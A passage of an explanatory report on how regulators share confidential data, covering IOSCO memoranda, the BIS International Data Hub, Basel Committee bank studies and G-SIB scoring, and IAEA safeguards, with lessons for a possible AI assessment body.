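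IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2016) also sets deadlines to speed up replies. A regulator has seven working days to acknowledge a request and another seven to give a progress report if the requesting regulator asks for one. The memorandum sets no fixed deadline for sending the evidence.

Regulators without the internet and telephone powers can sign at a lower tier. *IOSCO EMMOU*, a list that Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC, last updated in December 2025, has 20 entries in the full tier and nine in the lower tier. The lower tier includes the United Kingdom, Australia and Switzerland. One entry covers two South Korean regulators, so 30 bodies have signed in all, fewer than a quarter of the number that signed the original.

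Belgium has not signed the enhanced memorandum. Singapore has, at the full tier, but two regulators can use only an instrument that both have signed, so Belgium's request goes through under the 2002 memorandum. Telephone records could be the best evidence in Belgium's insider-dealing case if they showed that a director of the takeover target called the buyer the night before the purchase. Singapore might supply those records under the 2002 memorandum, because signatories promise each other the fullest help their laws permit, but Belgium cannot count on getting them.

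IOSCO does not penalize regulators for staying out of the enhanced memorandum. Applications came in so much more slowly than it had expected that it set up a group to find out why. The slow start suggests that the threat of losing votes and committee seats helped persuade regulators to sign the original memorandum. This is weak evidence, because the enhanced version also requires more intrusive powers, which parliaments might have been slow to grant even under pressure.

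### What an assessment body could take from it

An assessment body that wanted to study insider dealing around the world would have no central archive to search. The Belgian case file is in Brussels, and copies of parts of it are in Singapore and Belize. IOSCO collects annual statistics on the number of exchanges, but the regulators keep the evidence. Because the requests are also confidential, the body would not know which cases to ask about.

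It could not sign the memorandum and make its own requests, because only government regulators that belong to IOSCO may join. A signatory willing to help could not freely pass on files it had received from other regulators either. A general study of market abuse is not part of enforcing the law in a particular case, so the signatory would need the consent of the regulator that supplied each file. Regulators might well refuse consent for the most embarrassing cases.

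Under the 2002 text, the supplier's consent may not be enough to let a regulator share information with others. Paragraph 10(b) lets a regulator *use* information for a new purpose if the supplier agrees. But paragraph 11(b) bars *disclosing* it except for the enforcement purposes in paragraph 10(a) or in response to legal demands such as court orders. A cautious lawyer could conclude that, with Singapore's consent, the Belgians may study the Singapore file themselves but may not give it to a panel of scientists. The enhanced version is worded more loosely, allowing any disclosure contemplated in the document, and requires written consent.

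The files would also make a poor sample, since requests cover only conduct that a regulator already suspects. Under paragraph 13, signatories are supposed to make reasonable efforts to send one another useful information without waiting for a request, which helps a little. But those tip-offs also go from one regulator to another and are meant to help enforce the law.

Exchange on request also needs regulators with real power over the firms concerned. An IOSCO review of crypto-asset rules, published on Mondo Visione in October 2025, found that regulators made relatively limited use of existing ways to share information across borders, because many countries were still developing their rules for cooperation. Regulators needed to share information because most large crypto firms operate worldwide. AI regulators with new laws and few staff could easily face the same problem.

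The entry test would work just as well for purposes other than enforcement. An AI version could establish whether a regulator can make a developer hand over its safety test results, whether it may give them to a named assessment body, and which secrecy laws would prevent this. A regulator that failed would know what legislation it needed before anyone asked it for a sensitive file.

An assessment body could also adopt the use rules if it changed the stated purpose. A regulator could supply test results for a public report, with an agreed limit on how much detail the report may contain. The body would then not need new consent for each chapter, but it would still need consent to use the results for anything else. The rules on court orders and on members that leave could stay much as they are.

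The pressure to join would be much harder to copy. IOSCO could threaten its members with losing votes and seats they already valued, and regulators that signed got help with their own investigations. A new AI assessment body would have no such seats to take away, and it could offer regulators only a better report in exchange for confidential data.

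## The international bank data hub: pooling under a closed agreement

Exchanging data on request works when a regulator knows what to ask for, but in the autumn of 2008 bank supervisors did not know. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed, the US government had rescued the insurer AIG, and supervisors in several countries were trying to work out who else would lose money. Each could find out what its own banks were owed, but nobody could see the total across countries.

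Supervisors now pool these figures in the International Data Hub at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Basel-based bank for central banks. The hub holds confidential data on about 30 large banks and is far more closed than VigiBase. It has no public website, sells no extracts, and does not let academics apply for access.

### The table nobody had

In the mid-2000s, large banks thought they had found a way to make money at almost no risk. A bank would buy a top-rated security yielding, say, 0.25%, pay 0.15% to insure it against default, and keep the other 0.10%, or $10 million a year on $10 billion of securities. The bank would lose money only if the security and the insurer both failed. Because this was close to impossible under most models, the trade hardly appeared in reports to senior managers.

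Hsu (2023), in *Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference*, recalls how officials noticed the trade. Several examiners at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, where Hsu then worked, came across it at about the same time as analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The two groups compared notes and drew up a table with a row for each bank and a column for each of the few companies that sold most of the insurance. Hsu calls the totals "eye-opening". Those insurers all lost their top credit ratings in the crisis that followed.

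In the table, the officials used the full amount that each bank had insured rather than the market value of the insurance. While the securities still looked sound, the market values would have been close to zero and would have alarmed nobody.

The gaps went well beyond one trade. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, described them in a 2011 consultation paper, *Understanding Financial Linkages*. The FSB said authorities also lacked good figures on how much complex debt the biggest banks held, how much those banks would lose if its price fell, and who was lending them short-term money. It concedes that nobody can know whether better data would have changed any decisions.

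### The Top 20

The Senior Supervisors Group, a forum of supervisors from ten countries, improvised the first fix. Late in 2008 it began asking large banks for their 20 biggest exposures to each of three kinds of counterparty: other banks, other financial firms, and ordinary companies. A counterparty is the other party to a deal, and an exposure is roughly what the bank could lose if that party failed. Banks had to send daily reports, each due within two business days. From April 2011 the group accepted weekly reports instead, due within three business days.

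Hsu says these reports were highly valuable from 2011, when investors feared that Greece and then other euro countries would default. No other source showed authorities the banks' full exposure. He was speaking at a celebration of the project and didn't name a decision that the reports changed, but the claim is plausible because no single supervisor could have produced the same totals.

But the data were often bad. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Progress Report on Counterparty Data* (2014) covers 19 banks in eight jurisdictions. In 2012, four years after the exercise began, 13 of the banks met the standard for reporting on time, and only nine could update all seven of the most important measures often enough. Fourteen had trouble checking their figures properly before sending them. Two American banks sent worse data than in earlier years, mainly because the staff who produced the reports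 had left.

These banks were some of the richest companies in the world, and they were reporting their own largest risks at their supervisors' request. Anyone who designs a reporting form for a younger industry should expect several years of unreliable answers. The group noticed that banks did better when their own supervisor treated the reporting as a priority. Some banks that had struggled at first came to use the reports in their own risk management, which gave them a reason to get the numbers right.

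### The common template

Meanwhile, in November 2009, the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of the largest economies, had asked for a permanent arrangement. They called on the FSB to improve the sharing of data on links between individual financial institutions, and to develop a common template for the largest institutions. The FSB started with "global systemically important banks", those whose failure could damage the financial system worldwide.

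The template collects two main types of data. Institution-to-institution data identify both parties, as in "Bank X has lent $2 billion to Company Y". Institution-to-aggregate data identify only the bank and group the other parties, as in "Bank X has lent $9 billion to companies in Russia". Regulators can use the first type to see how one failure could spread to other firms, and the second to see whether many banks are exposed to the same country or market, even if they have no borrower in common.

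The FSB proposed that each bank list its 50 largest counterparties by name and split its exposure to each into eight types, such as loans, securities and derivatives. Each bank would also name the 50 firms that lent it the most and report how soon it had to repay them.

Cost was a harder question for the grouped data. In the most detailed version, a bank would divide its exposures to 30 countries by sector, financial instrument, currency and time to repayment all at once, filling in up to 126,000 boxes each quarter for every measure of exposure. A cheaper option used two smaller tables with about 4,000 boxes in total. But supervisors could not have used them to find out how much of the banks' lending to Spanish companies was in dollars and due within a month, because neither table would have shown country, currency and repayment date together.

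The FSB planned to introduce the template in three phases, and every one started late:

| Phase | New data | Planned for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largest exposures to named counterparties, plus simple country and sector figures that banks already reported | End of 2012 | Began in March 2013 |
| 2 | Largest lenders to each bank, by name | End of 2013 | Began in 2014 |
| 3 | Detailed balance sheets by country, sector, instrument, currency and time to repayment | End of 2014 | Approved in 2015, but still to come in mid-2017 |

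The hub opened at the start of phase 1, which the FSB (2013) announced that April. It took over the Top 20 and expanded it into a Top 50. The later dates come from *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects*, a 2017 conference paper by Tissot and Bese Goksu, officials at the BIS and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). By Hsu's speech in October 2023, the hub also held balance-sheet data.

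The simple country figures in phase 1 were a good place to start because banks already sent them to their national authorities. The authorities added them up so that the BIS could publish totals for each country's banks. For the hub, the authorities also passed on each bank's figures confidentially, which required almost no extra work from the banks.

### From a bank to the hub and back

A French bank, for example, first has to add up its dealings with each counterparty across all its branches and subsidiaries. This is hard because the counterparty may also trade through dozens of companies with different names. The bank sends the completed template to its home authority, which checks the figures and passes them to the hub. The hub's staff run their own checks, combine the figures with those from other countries, and write reports for the participating supervisors.

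The French supervisor's report covers links among all the reporting banks, as well as their exposures to important counterparties elsewhere. If something in it looks dangerous, the supervisor can raise it with the French bank or with the supervisors of the other banks involved. The hub has no power over any bank, so it depends on each home authority to make its banks report and to act on the reports it sends back.

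In a made-up case, a bond insurer has $12 billion available to pay claims. Three banks have each insured securities with it, and their supervisors want to know what would happen if those securities became worthless:

| Bank | Amount insured | Could the insurer pay this bank alone? | Loss if all three claim at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | $8 billion | Yes | $4 billion |
| Canadian | $6 billion | Yes | $3 billion |
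| Swiss | $10 billion | Yes | $5 billion |
| All three | $24 billion | No | $12 billion |

Each supervisor, doing its job properly but looking only at its own bank, would wrongly conclude that the insurer had enough money. Together the banks have insured twice what it can pay, so each would get back only 50 cents on the dollar.

The other data in the template help show how bad this could get. If the grouped figures show that all three banks are heavily exposed to Spanish commercial property, the insured securities may well depend on the same market, and the claims could easily arrive together. The funding data might show that the French and Canadian banks are among the Swiss bank's largest lenders. If they stopped lending after hearing about its $5 billion loss, the Swiss bank could run out of cash.

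The hub would also miss a counterparty that ranked 51st at each of 30 banks, however large the combined exposure. The FSB considered asking for ten more names, or for ten that the authorities would choose, and it proposed special requests for extra data in a crisis. The hub also cannot count transactions by banks outside the pool. If a fourth bank in a country that does not take part had insured another $12 billion, the hub would still show a total of $24 billion instead of the true $36 billion, and the French bank would lose $5.3 billion rather than $4 billion.

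Some of the world's most important banks are outside the data hub. Tissot and Bese Goksu explain that a number of them were exempt from reporting because their headquarters were in jurisdictions that had not joined. According to Hsu, 25 global systemically important banks took part in 2023, along with five banks that matter mainly in their own countries, from 11 jurisdictions in all. The 25 were more than 80% of all global systemically important banks, so about five were missing.

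Outsiders have little evidence of how well the hub works. Hsu lists its studies on subjects such as dollar funding and derivatives, but they are confidential. He thinks the main benefit comes less from the reports than from the discussions needed to produce them. Credit Suisse had reported its exposures since October 2008, and in March 2023 it needed a rescue by its rival UBS. Hsu does not mention the rescue in his speech that October. The hub was built to address a different danger, and regulators cannot use a table of large counterparties to predict when ordinary customers will panic and withdraw their money.

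### Getting in

The members share data under a memorandum of understanding called the Multilateral Framework. The Hub Governance Group, made up of senior officials from the member supervisors, oversees what the hub collects and who sees it. The FSB helped set up the hub but does not control it.

Before joining, the participating jurisdictions assessed one another's confidentiality regimes. IOSCO's screening teams mostly check whether a securities regulator can obtain information and send it abroad, but for the hub, the bigger concern is whether a supervisor can keep the information it receives confidential. For example, a French official might reasonably ask whether a court, a parliament or a newspaper could force a foreign supervisor to hand over a report on French banks.

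The FSB's 2011 paper outlined a standard under which everyone with access would have a legal or contractual duty of secrecy and would see only what their job required. The hub would need systems to detect leaks, with severe penalties for anyone responsible. National laws would still apply, and some might have to change. The penalties would presumably have to come from those laws.

Tissot and Bese Goksu note that much of the grouped data was already public in the United States, while other jurisdictions had stricter secrecy rules. Another problem is that the named data can identify counterparties that never agreed to report anything and whose own regulators may not belong to the hub. In the example, the insurer's regulator might be the last to learn that three foreign supervisors were worried about the insurer.

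Participating supervisors benefit from the arrangement because one that contributes data on two banks gets reports that draw on about 30, which it would lose if it left. But the BIS sends the regular reports only to supervisors in the reporting banks' home jurisdictions. A small country where foreign banks do most of the lending gets no reports if it has no reporting bank of its own, even though it may have as much to fear from the failure of one of those foreign banks as the bank's home country does.

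### The argument over access

Tissot and Bese Goksu describe sharing data with the IMF, the FSB and the BIS itself as a key objective at the hub's launch. Under the FSB's draft principles, international agencies should have the information they needed to do their jobs, subject to strict confidentiality. But when the hub opened in 2013, only the participating supervisors received its reports.

Both sides had reasonable arguments. The IMF monitors the economies of nearly every country, including those with no supervisor in the hub, and it could warn a government that several foreign banks might pull out at once. But the supervisors had promised their banks secrecy, and sharing the data with more readers made a leak more likely, which could cause a bank run.

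By 2017 the Governance Group had agreed in principle to give the international bodies some tailored reports that would not identify the reporting banks. The two sides were still settling the practical details, more than four years after the hub opened. (Tissot and Bese Goksu worked for two of the bodies that wanted access, though they describe the delay without complaint.)

The two sides eventually agreed on a narrow form of access. According to the BIS, designated staff at selected international institutions receive special reports "from time to time". The reports contain only aggregate figures, and every member authority has to approve. Hsu's speech describes the access slightly more favorably, with the IMF, the FSB and the BIS receiving aggregated monitoring reports. The BIS also needs permission, even though it hosts the hub. The staff who run the hub handle figures on named banks, but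 the BIS as an institution receives only aggregate figures, like the other outside bodies.

This is a strict form of originator consent, because one refusal is enough to stop a report. If 11 jurisdictions each independently approved 95% of requests, only about 57% of requests would be approved by all of them. In practice the members probably talk to one another first, and the staff who draft a request can avoid anything members are likely to object to.

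The aggregation may do more damage than the vetoes. In the insurer example, the IMF might learn from an aggregate report that large banks had $24 billion of protection from insurance companies. That could be harmless if it were spread over ten insurers. It is dangerous because one company sold all of it, which a report that lists only sectors would not show.

The Inter-Agency Group on Economic and Financial Statistics, which includes the IMF and the BIS, has suggested ways to loosen such rules. Its *Update on the Data Gaps Initiative and the Outcome of the Workshop* (2017) encourages countries to consider "passive confidentiality", under which an authority keeps a figure secret only if the firm that reported it asks. Trade statisticians have worked this way for decades. The group also notes that the need for secrecy may fade with time, and that some national authorities treat figures as confidential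 even when they are already on the web. These ideas would suit the grouped data better than the named links, which few banks would agree to release.

The FSB had also wanted to publish some of the template's data, and in 2011 it planned to ask a small group which standardised figures should become public within a year of the launch. The BIS now says the hub's data cannot go to anyone outside the member authorities and the selected institutions. An assessment body in the hub's position could not cite its best evidence. A body outside such a hub would be worse off than the IMF, which has a recognised role in financial stability and the backing of powerful governments.

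### Beyond the banks

The hub collects data from banks, but much of the risk has moved outside them. Firms such as investment funds and insurers held 51% of the world's financial assets after growing 9.4% in 2024, twice as fast as banks, according to XBRL International's *FSB annual report flags data gaps as nonbank finance risk rises* (2026).

The current worry is hedge funds that trade government bonds. In the basis trade, a fund buys a bond and sells a futures contract, which is a promise to deliver such a bond later at a price fixed now. The fund earns only the small gap between the two prices, so it borrows heavily to make the trade worthwhile, often in the repo market, where the bonds secure the loan. If lenders demand their money back, many funds may have to sell bonds at once.

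Funds now pose a problem similar to that of the bond insurers. A fund can borrow from several banks in different countries, and no bank or supervisor necessarily sees the whole debt. The hub can help by adding up what its members' banks have lent to a fund, if the fund is large enough to appear on the banks' lists. But it does not collect the fund's own accounts, and the FSB, which is trying to measure the risk, does not get the hub's named data.

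The FSB (2025) set up a task force on the problem and chose borrowing by funds in government bond markets as a test case. It found that some investors, such as the private firms that manage rich families' money, typically do not have to report to any regulator. Hedge funds usually do, but often only quarterly and without enough detail. When an authority does have good data, the law may forbid it from sharing figures on a named fund, sometimes even with another authority in the same country.

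Collecting data internationally can be slow. An earlier FSB project began collecting national figures on repo and similar lending in January 2019, but by May 2025 only Japan and Mexico were reporting on all of those markets, with Australia and Canada reporting on repo alone. The FSB blames technical and legal obstacles, including confidentiality. In February 2026 the FSB (2026) was still urging authorities to close the gaps in repo data. The hub holds more sensitive data but was easier to start, because it inherited 19 banks that already reported and supervisors with direct authority over them.

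Governments have shown little interest in a stronger duty to share. The FSB had proposed that authorities share information on these risks across borders "proactively". Swissinfo reported that under the FSB's final 2025 recommendations, authorities need to do so only where they decide it would help them.

The task force missed its mid-2026 deadline to report. *The Financial Stability Board Is Preparing a Consultation on Measuring Hedge Fund* (2026), a trade-press summary of reporting by Bloomberg, attributes the delay to inconsistent definitions and limits on sharing information across borders. Wood (2026), in *FSB may need help on hedge fund blindspots*, also points to the data-sharing rules. In mid-November the FSB was preparing to ask the public how to collect the data, a process likely to run into 2027. The FSB estimates that hedge funds had by then borrowed almost $3 trillion in repo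 markets.

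## Basel Committee studies: from confidential bank data to published findings

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose staff also work at the BIS, writes the international rules on how much capital banks need to absorb losses. Like the data hub, it collects confidential bank data, partly to find out how its current rules, known as Basel III, affect banks. Almost nobody outside the supervisors sees the hub's findings, but the committee publishes results that anyone can cite.

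The Basel Committee publishes a monitoring report twice a year, which gives averages for large groups of banks without naming any of them. Once a year it also scores the world's largest banks by how much damage their failure would do, and the published results include the banks' names.

### From a workbook to an average

The best-known figure in the monitoring report is the common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio. CET1 is mainly shareholders' money, which a bank can lose and still repay everyone it owes. The ratio is CET1 divided by the bank's assets, with risky assets counted more heavily than safe ones. A bank with €14 billion of CET1 and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 14%.

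A participating Canadian bank enters its figures for the end of June or December in a workbook, the common template. The Basel Committee publishes a blank copy, and its *Basel III monitoring and QIS* page also provides instructions, answers to frequent questions and the checks the data must pass. Outsiders can therefore see exactly what data the committee requests, but not any bank's figures.

The bank sends the workbook to Canada's banking supervisor, its home authority. The supervisor checks the figures and passes them to the committee's secretariat in Basel, which combines them with figures from other countries. The group behind the study includes officials from 26 countries and territories and from the European Central Bank (ECB), and some of them helped the secretariat with the analysis, according to the Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026). If a Canadian figure looks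 odd, the staff in Basel can ask a colleague already working on the study, who can check with the bank.

Banks take part voluntarily, although some supervisors make them report similar data at home. The March report used data from 150 banks, including 101 "Group 1" banks, which operate internationally and have more than €3 billion of Tier 1 capital (CET1 plus some other funds that can absorb losses). Some countries supplied figures for all their Group 1 banks. Coverage of the other banks was lower and varied by country.

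The next report came out on September 23, 2026. Alves (2026), in *Basileia III*, an article in a Portuguese business newspaper, gives the main results for Group 1 banks:

| | June 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CET1 ratio under current rules | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| CET1 ratio if the final Basel III rules applied in full | 13.4% | 13.6% |
| Extra Tier 1 capital that the final rules would require | 1.7% | 2.2% |
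| Capital shortfall | €0.9 billion | €1.2 billion |
| Total assets | €58.9 trillion | €69.2 trillion |

By publishing the shortfall, the committee can show that one or more large banks are short of capital, and that the gap is tiny relative to the industry, without naming the banks. The supervisors know which banks they are. The committee can also describe the weakest banks without identifying them. Alves reports, for example, that every bank in the sample had more than the minimum amount of cash and other liquid assets.

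The figures were almost nine months old when published, which made them less likely to alarm depositors but too old to serve as an early warning.

### A sample that keeps changing

Most of the 17% increase in the last row of the table probably came from adding banks to the sample, since large banks do not normally grow that much in six months. The committee also gives the added banks as its main explanation for the rise in extra capital from 1.7% to 2.2%.

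Investment Executive's *Global banks bolster capital positions* (2025) put the number of Group 1 banks in the sample at 116 for the end of 2024. By June 2025, the number had fallen to 101. If a few weak banks stop reporting, the average capital ratio rises even though no bank has become safer.

To deal with this, the committee also calculates trends for a fixed set of banks that reported throughout. In the first half of 2025, the average CET1 ratio for all Group 1 banks stayed at 13.9%, while the ratio for the fixed set rose slightly to 14.1%. The fixed set is better for judging change, but it leaves out every bank with gaps in its record.

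A reader who sees only the headline number can easily miss all this. Mok (2026), in *Basel III capital hit on G-Sibs jumps sixfold in H2 2025*, reported that the extra capital needed by the most systemically important banks had reached 1.8%. The committee's explanation for Group 1 may well apply to part of that jump too. (The March report put the June figure at 0.4%, which would make the increase less than fivefold, so the committee has presumably revised it.)

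Many banks also leave parts of the workbook blank. The March estimate of extra capital rests on 85 of the 101 Group 1 banks, and only 13 of the 85 are in the Americas. Those 13 showed an average fall of 1.7%, compared with a rise of 3.9% for banks outside Europe and the Americas. With so few banks in a region, one large bank's data could change the average considerably.

Corrections can change the findings as well. The BIS page for the report on the end of 2024 states that no bank in the sample had a capital shortfall. The BIS reissued that report in November 2025 after one jurisdiction sent corrected data. By March 2026, the Basel Committee's table showed a shortfall of €2.4 billion for the end of 2024. The committee's general explanation for such revisions is that some banks had updated their old figures and the calculations now included more national requirements. The shortfall is tiny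 compared with the roughly €3 trillion of CET1 capital that Group 1 banks hold, but it made the earlier finding out of date.

The March report also gives conflicting figures for a separate requirement, under which the most important banks must hold enough capital and special debt to cover the cost of their own failure. The text gives a shortfall of €3.2 billion under the current rules. The table gives €24.6 billion under the current rules and €3.2 billion under the final ones. Outsiders cannot check the banks' confidential returns to find out which is correct.

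Banks may also have reasons to skew their answers. The committee adds worksheets to the workbook when it is considering new rules, and a bank that dislikes a proposal would want it to look expensive. The fixed definitions and supervisors who already know the bank's accounts limit how much it can exaggerate. A voluntary survey without these checks would be much easier to manipulate.

### Scoring banks by name

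The yearly exercise identifies the global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, which must hold extra capital. *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of the Basel Committee's rulebook, sets out the rules. The sample of banks that must report consists of the 75 largest in the world, any other bank that was a G-SIB the year before, and any that national supervisors add.

The committee uses 13 indicators, such as a bank's total exposures or the payments it handles. For each one, it works out the bank's share of the total for the whole sample:

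Indicator score = (bank's amount / sample total) × 10,000

If a bank has exposures of €2,000 billion and the sample total is €80,000 billion, its share is 2.5%, so its score is 250 basis points (hundredths of a percent).

The indicators fall into five categories, each worth 20% of the overall score. The last column gives scores for the same made-up bank:

| Category | What the committee measures | Score |
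|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 250 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities outside the home country | 120 |
| Interconnectedness | Money owed by and to other financial firms, and securities issued | 130 |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients, payments, underwriting and trading volume | 70 |
| Complexity | Derivatives, hard-to-value assets, and securities held for trading or sale | 100 |
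| Overall | Average of the five | 134 |

Indicators within a category have equal weight, except that underwriting and trading volume each have half the weight of the other two substitutability indicators. The committee caps the substitutability score at 500 because it found in 2013 that the category had more influence than intended on the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody of clients' assets.

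The cutoff is 130, so this bank is a G-SIB. Each further 100 points puts a bank in a higher bucket with a larger capital requirement. Because scores are shares of a total, the bank could also move up a bucket without growing if other banks shrank.

Supervisors can override the formula only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence. Because supervisors may favor their own banks, the rules require a home supervisor to make a stronger case for lowering its bank's capital requirement than for raising it. A foreign supervisor needs the stronger case for raising the requirement, which makes it harder to use the process to burden a competitor's banks. The FSB and national authorities make the final decisions in consultation with the committee.

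The committee approved the results of the 2025 assessment in October, and the FSB published the list of G-SIBs in November. On the same day, the Basel Committee (2025) released the sample totals and the indicators for each bank. National authorities must also require banks with exposures above €200 billion to publish their own 13 indicators, and to correct them if the figures used for the score differ. Outsiders can then check a bank's score, which they cannot do with the averages in the monitoring report.

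The committee can name banks here partly because the indicators are already public, and partly because the score estimates how much harm a bank's failure would cause, not how likely it is to fail. Depositors who learn that a bank is important to the world economy have no reason to withdraw their money, and may even expect the government to rescue the bank. A list of banks with capital shortfalls, however, could prompt withdrawals.

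### Shrinking for the year-end

The committee publishes the formula and the cutoff so that banks can see how their actions affect their scores. Banks can also use them to lower their scores while remaining just as important for most of the year. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021) point out in *Is Window Dressing By Banks Systemically Important?* that the scores depend mostly on year-end balance sheets. A bank can shrink its balance sheet just before the year ends and expand it again in January, a practice known as window-dressing.

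The made-up bank would not need to shrink much. Suppose it cut its exposures by 10% in December, from €2,000 billion to €1,800 billion, by letting short-term loans run out:

| How the committee measures exposures | Exposures counted | Size score | Overall score | G-SIB? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-end, with no December cut | €2,000 billion | 250 | 134 | Yes |
| Year-end, after the December cut | €1,800 billion | 225 | 129 | No |
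| Average over the year, with the December cut | €1,983 billion | 248 | 134 | Yes |

(This ignores the slight fall in the sample total, and the fact that the cut would probably lower other indicators too.)

Banks just above the cutoff or a bucket boundary have the strongest incentive to lower their scores. A bank with a score of 180 would gain little from a five-point drop, because it would stay in the same bucket. A small average effect across all banks could therefore hide the few cases where a drop changes a bank's capital requirement.

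The practice also affects other firms. If several large banks stop making short-term loans in the last days of December, borrowers who rely on those loans may have trouble replacing them. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024), a consultation on changing the rules, calls window-dressing "unacceptable" and warns that it could disrupt financial markets.

It is harder to prove that banks do this on purpose, because business can slow down at the end of the year anyway and a dip in December might have nothing to do with the rules. In *Policy options to address window dressing in the G-SIB framework*, an ECB article, Torstensson and Welz (2023) treat seasonal changes and window-dressing as separate problems, but find that both distort a score based on a single date. They argue that this leads to misleading disclosures and poor measurement of banks' risks.

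The committee based its case for reform partly on *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, in which Naylor, Corrias and Welz present what they call causal evidence that the scoring rules encourage the practice. Their evidence comes from a quantitative impact study, the same kind of data collection that the committee uses for its monitoring reports. Confidential data from banks thus helped show that the year-end figures behind the banks' public scores could mislead.

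The Institute of International Finance, a banking trade group, disputed this in a joint response with other trade groups, writing that the proposal did not rest on robust evidence of window-dressing (IIF 2024). Its members would gain from lower scores, so it had a reason to object, but the committee also acknowledged some uncertainty in the data, according to the rating agency S&P in Retail Banker International. The regulators' evidence is also less independent than it looks, because Welz co-wrote both papers and Torstensson belongs to the group that runs the monitoring exercise.

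In March 2024 the Basel Committee (2024) proposed that banks report averages over the year instead of year-end values. As the last row of the table shows, averaging would remove nearly all the benefit of a December cut. But banks would have to calculate many of the indicators repeatedly during the year. S&P thought some form of averaging was highly likely because the committee already used it for another capital measure. It expected any change to take effect from January 2027.

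The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on window-dressing on October 16, 2026, more than two and a half years after the proposal. The same day, it opened a consultation on the whole scoring method. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, calculated that raising the €200 billion threshold to €350 billion could free 24 banks from reporting. That would save those banks some work, but outsiders could check fewer banks' figures.

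## IAEA safeguards: keeping states' secrets while judging their compliance

The Basel Committee relies on national supervisors to check their own banks. The IAEA sends its own inspectors to check states' uranium, because few governments would trust a rival to check its own. The agency calls these checks safeguards, and people often propose it as a model for overseeing AI.

IAEA inspectors learn where a country keeps its uranium and how its plants work. The agency has to protect that information and still tell other governments whether the country is using its material only for peaceful purposes.

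### What states declare and inspectors measure

A country does not accept inspections just by joining the IAEA, as Rockwood (2013) explains in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards*. It also has to sign a safeguards agreement, which sets narrower limits than the agency's founding Statute. The Statute, in force since 1957, gives inspectors access at all times to any place, data or person they need to account for nuclear material. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every country that has joined it, except the recognised nuclear-weapon states, to sign a safeguards agreement covering all its nuclear material in peaceful use.

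These agreements follow a standard text from 1972, INFCIRC/153. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints it along with the other main safeguards texts.

Suppose a plant in South Korea makes fuel for reactors. The plant records all the uranium it receives and ships, and the government, the home authority here, reports the changes to the agency within 30 days of the end of each month. When the plant takes stock, the government sends a further report with fixed entries, which serves as a common template:

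| Entry | Uranium |
|---|---|
| In the plant at the last stocktaking | 40,000 kg |
| Received since then | 100,000 kg |
| Shipped out since then | 95,000 kg |
| What should be there | 45,000 kg |
| What the staff find | 44,960 kg |
| Material unaccounted for | 40 kg |

A gap of 40 kg can arise without any loss, because scales are imperfect and some uranium sticks to the inside of pipes. If measurement errors could add up to 100 kg either way, the actual loss could be anywhere from zero to 140 kg. In its formal conclusion for each part of a plant, the agency gives the amount unaccounted for and the limits of accuracy. Inspectors also use seals and cameras, which can reveal that someone has moved material even when the loss is too small to show up in the measurements.

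On a routine visit, inspectors compare the plant's records with the government's reports, take their own measurements and test the instruments. They may go only to the "strategic points" that the agency and the government have agreed on. They usually give a day's or a week's notice, depending on the plant, but some visits can be unannounced.

The agreement also limits how much inspecting the agency can do. For most plants that handle plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5%, the formula is:

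Maximum inspection per year = 30 × √E person-days

E is the amount of material in "effective kilograms". The limit for such a plant is never lower than 450 person-days. A plant with 400 effective kilograms can receive up to 600 person-days of inspection, and a plant with four times as much material can receive at most twice as much.

An effective kilogram takes account of how close the material is to weapons use. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the agency multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment, so 100 kg at 60% counts as 36 effective kilograms and 100 kg at 5% as 0.25.

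These checks start from what a government has declared, so they are little help in finding a plant it never mentioned. In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran had built nuclear facilities without telling the agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026).

The Additional Protocol, a model text from 1997, gives the agency more ways to find hidden nuclear work. A country that adopts it describes every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its exports of specialised equipment and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. It also reports related research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already inspecting the site. They can also wipe surfaces and test the samples for traces of uranium. These samples can show that someone handled enriched uranium, but they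 reveal little about how the machinery works.

### From measurements to a conclusion

The IAEA concluded from its work in 2024 that declared nuclear material in 31 countries, including Iran, "remained in peaceful activities". Iran quoted this sentence in its defence in June 2025, in a reply that the agency circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The 31 belonged to a group of 32 countries without an Additional Protocol in force. According to Iran's account of the agency's figures, Iran had 21 of the 100 facilities in this group and received 493 of the 682 inspections.

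On June 12, 2025, nine days after that reply, the agency's 35-country Board of Governors found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The two conclusions are compatible because the first covers only material that Iran had declared, while the second concerns Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at undeclared sites. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to the Board, explains that the agency cannot give credible assurance about undeclared material in Iran unless Iran applies the Additional Protocol.

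The agency bases such judgements on more than its measurements. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) describes looking at the state as a whole, including how well its national system controls nuclear material. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency used all the relevant information it had, including material from other governments, for the assessment that preceded the June 2025 finding.

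Iran said that the agency had relied on forged photographs and documents from Israel, and had made new claims without showing Iran the supporting documents. Iran has an obvious interest in discrediting the evidence, but the system does have a real weakness. It protects the secrets of governments that supply intelligence as well as those under inspection, so a country may have to answer evidence it cannot examine.

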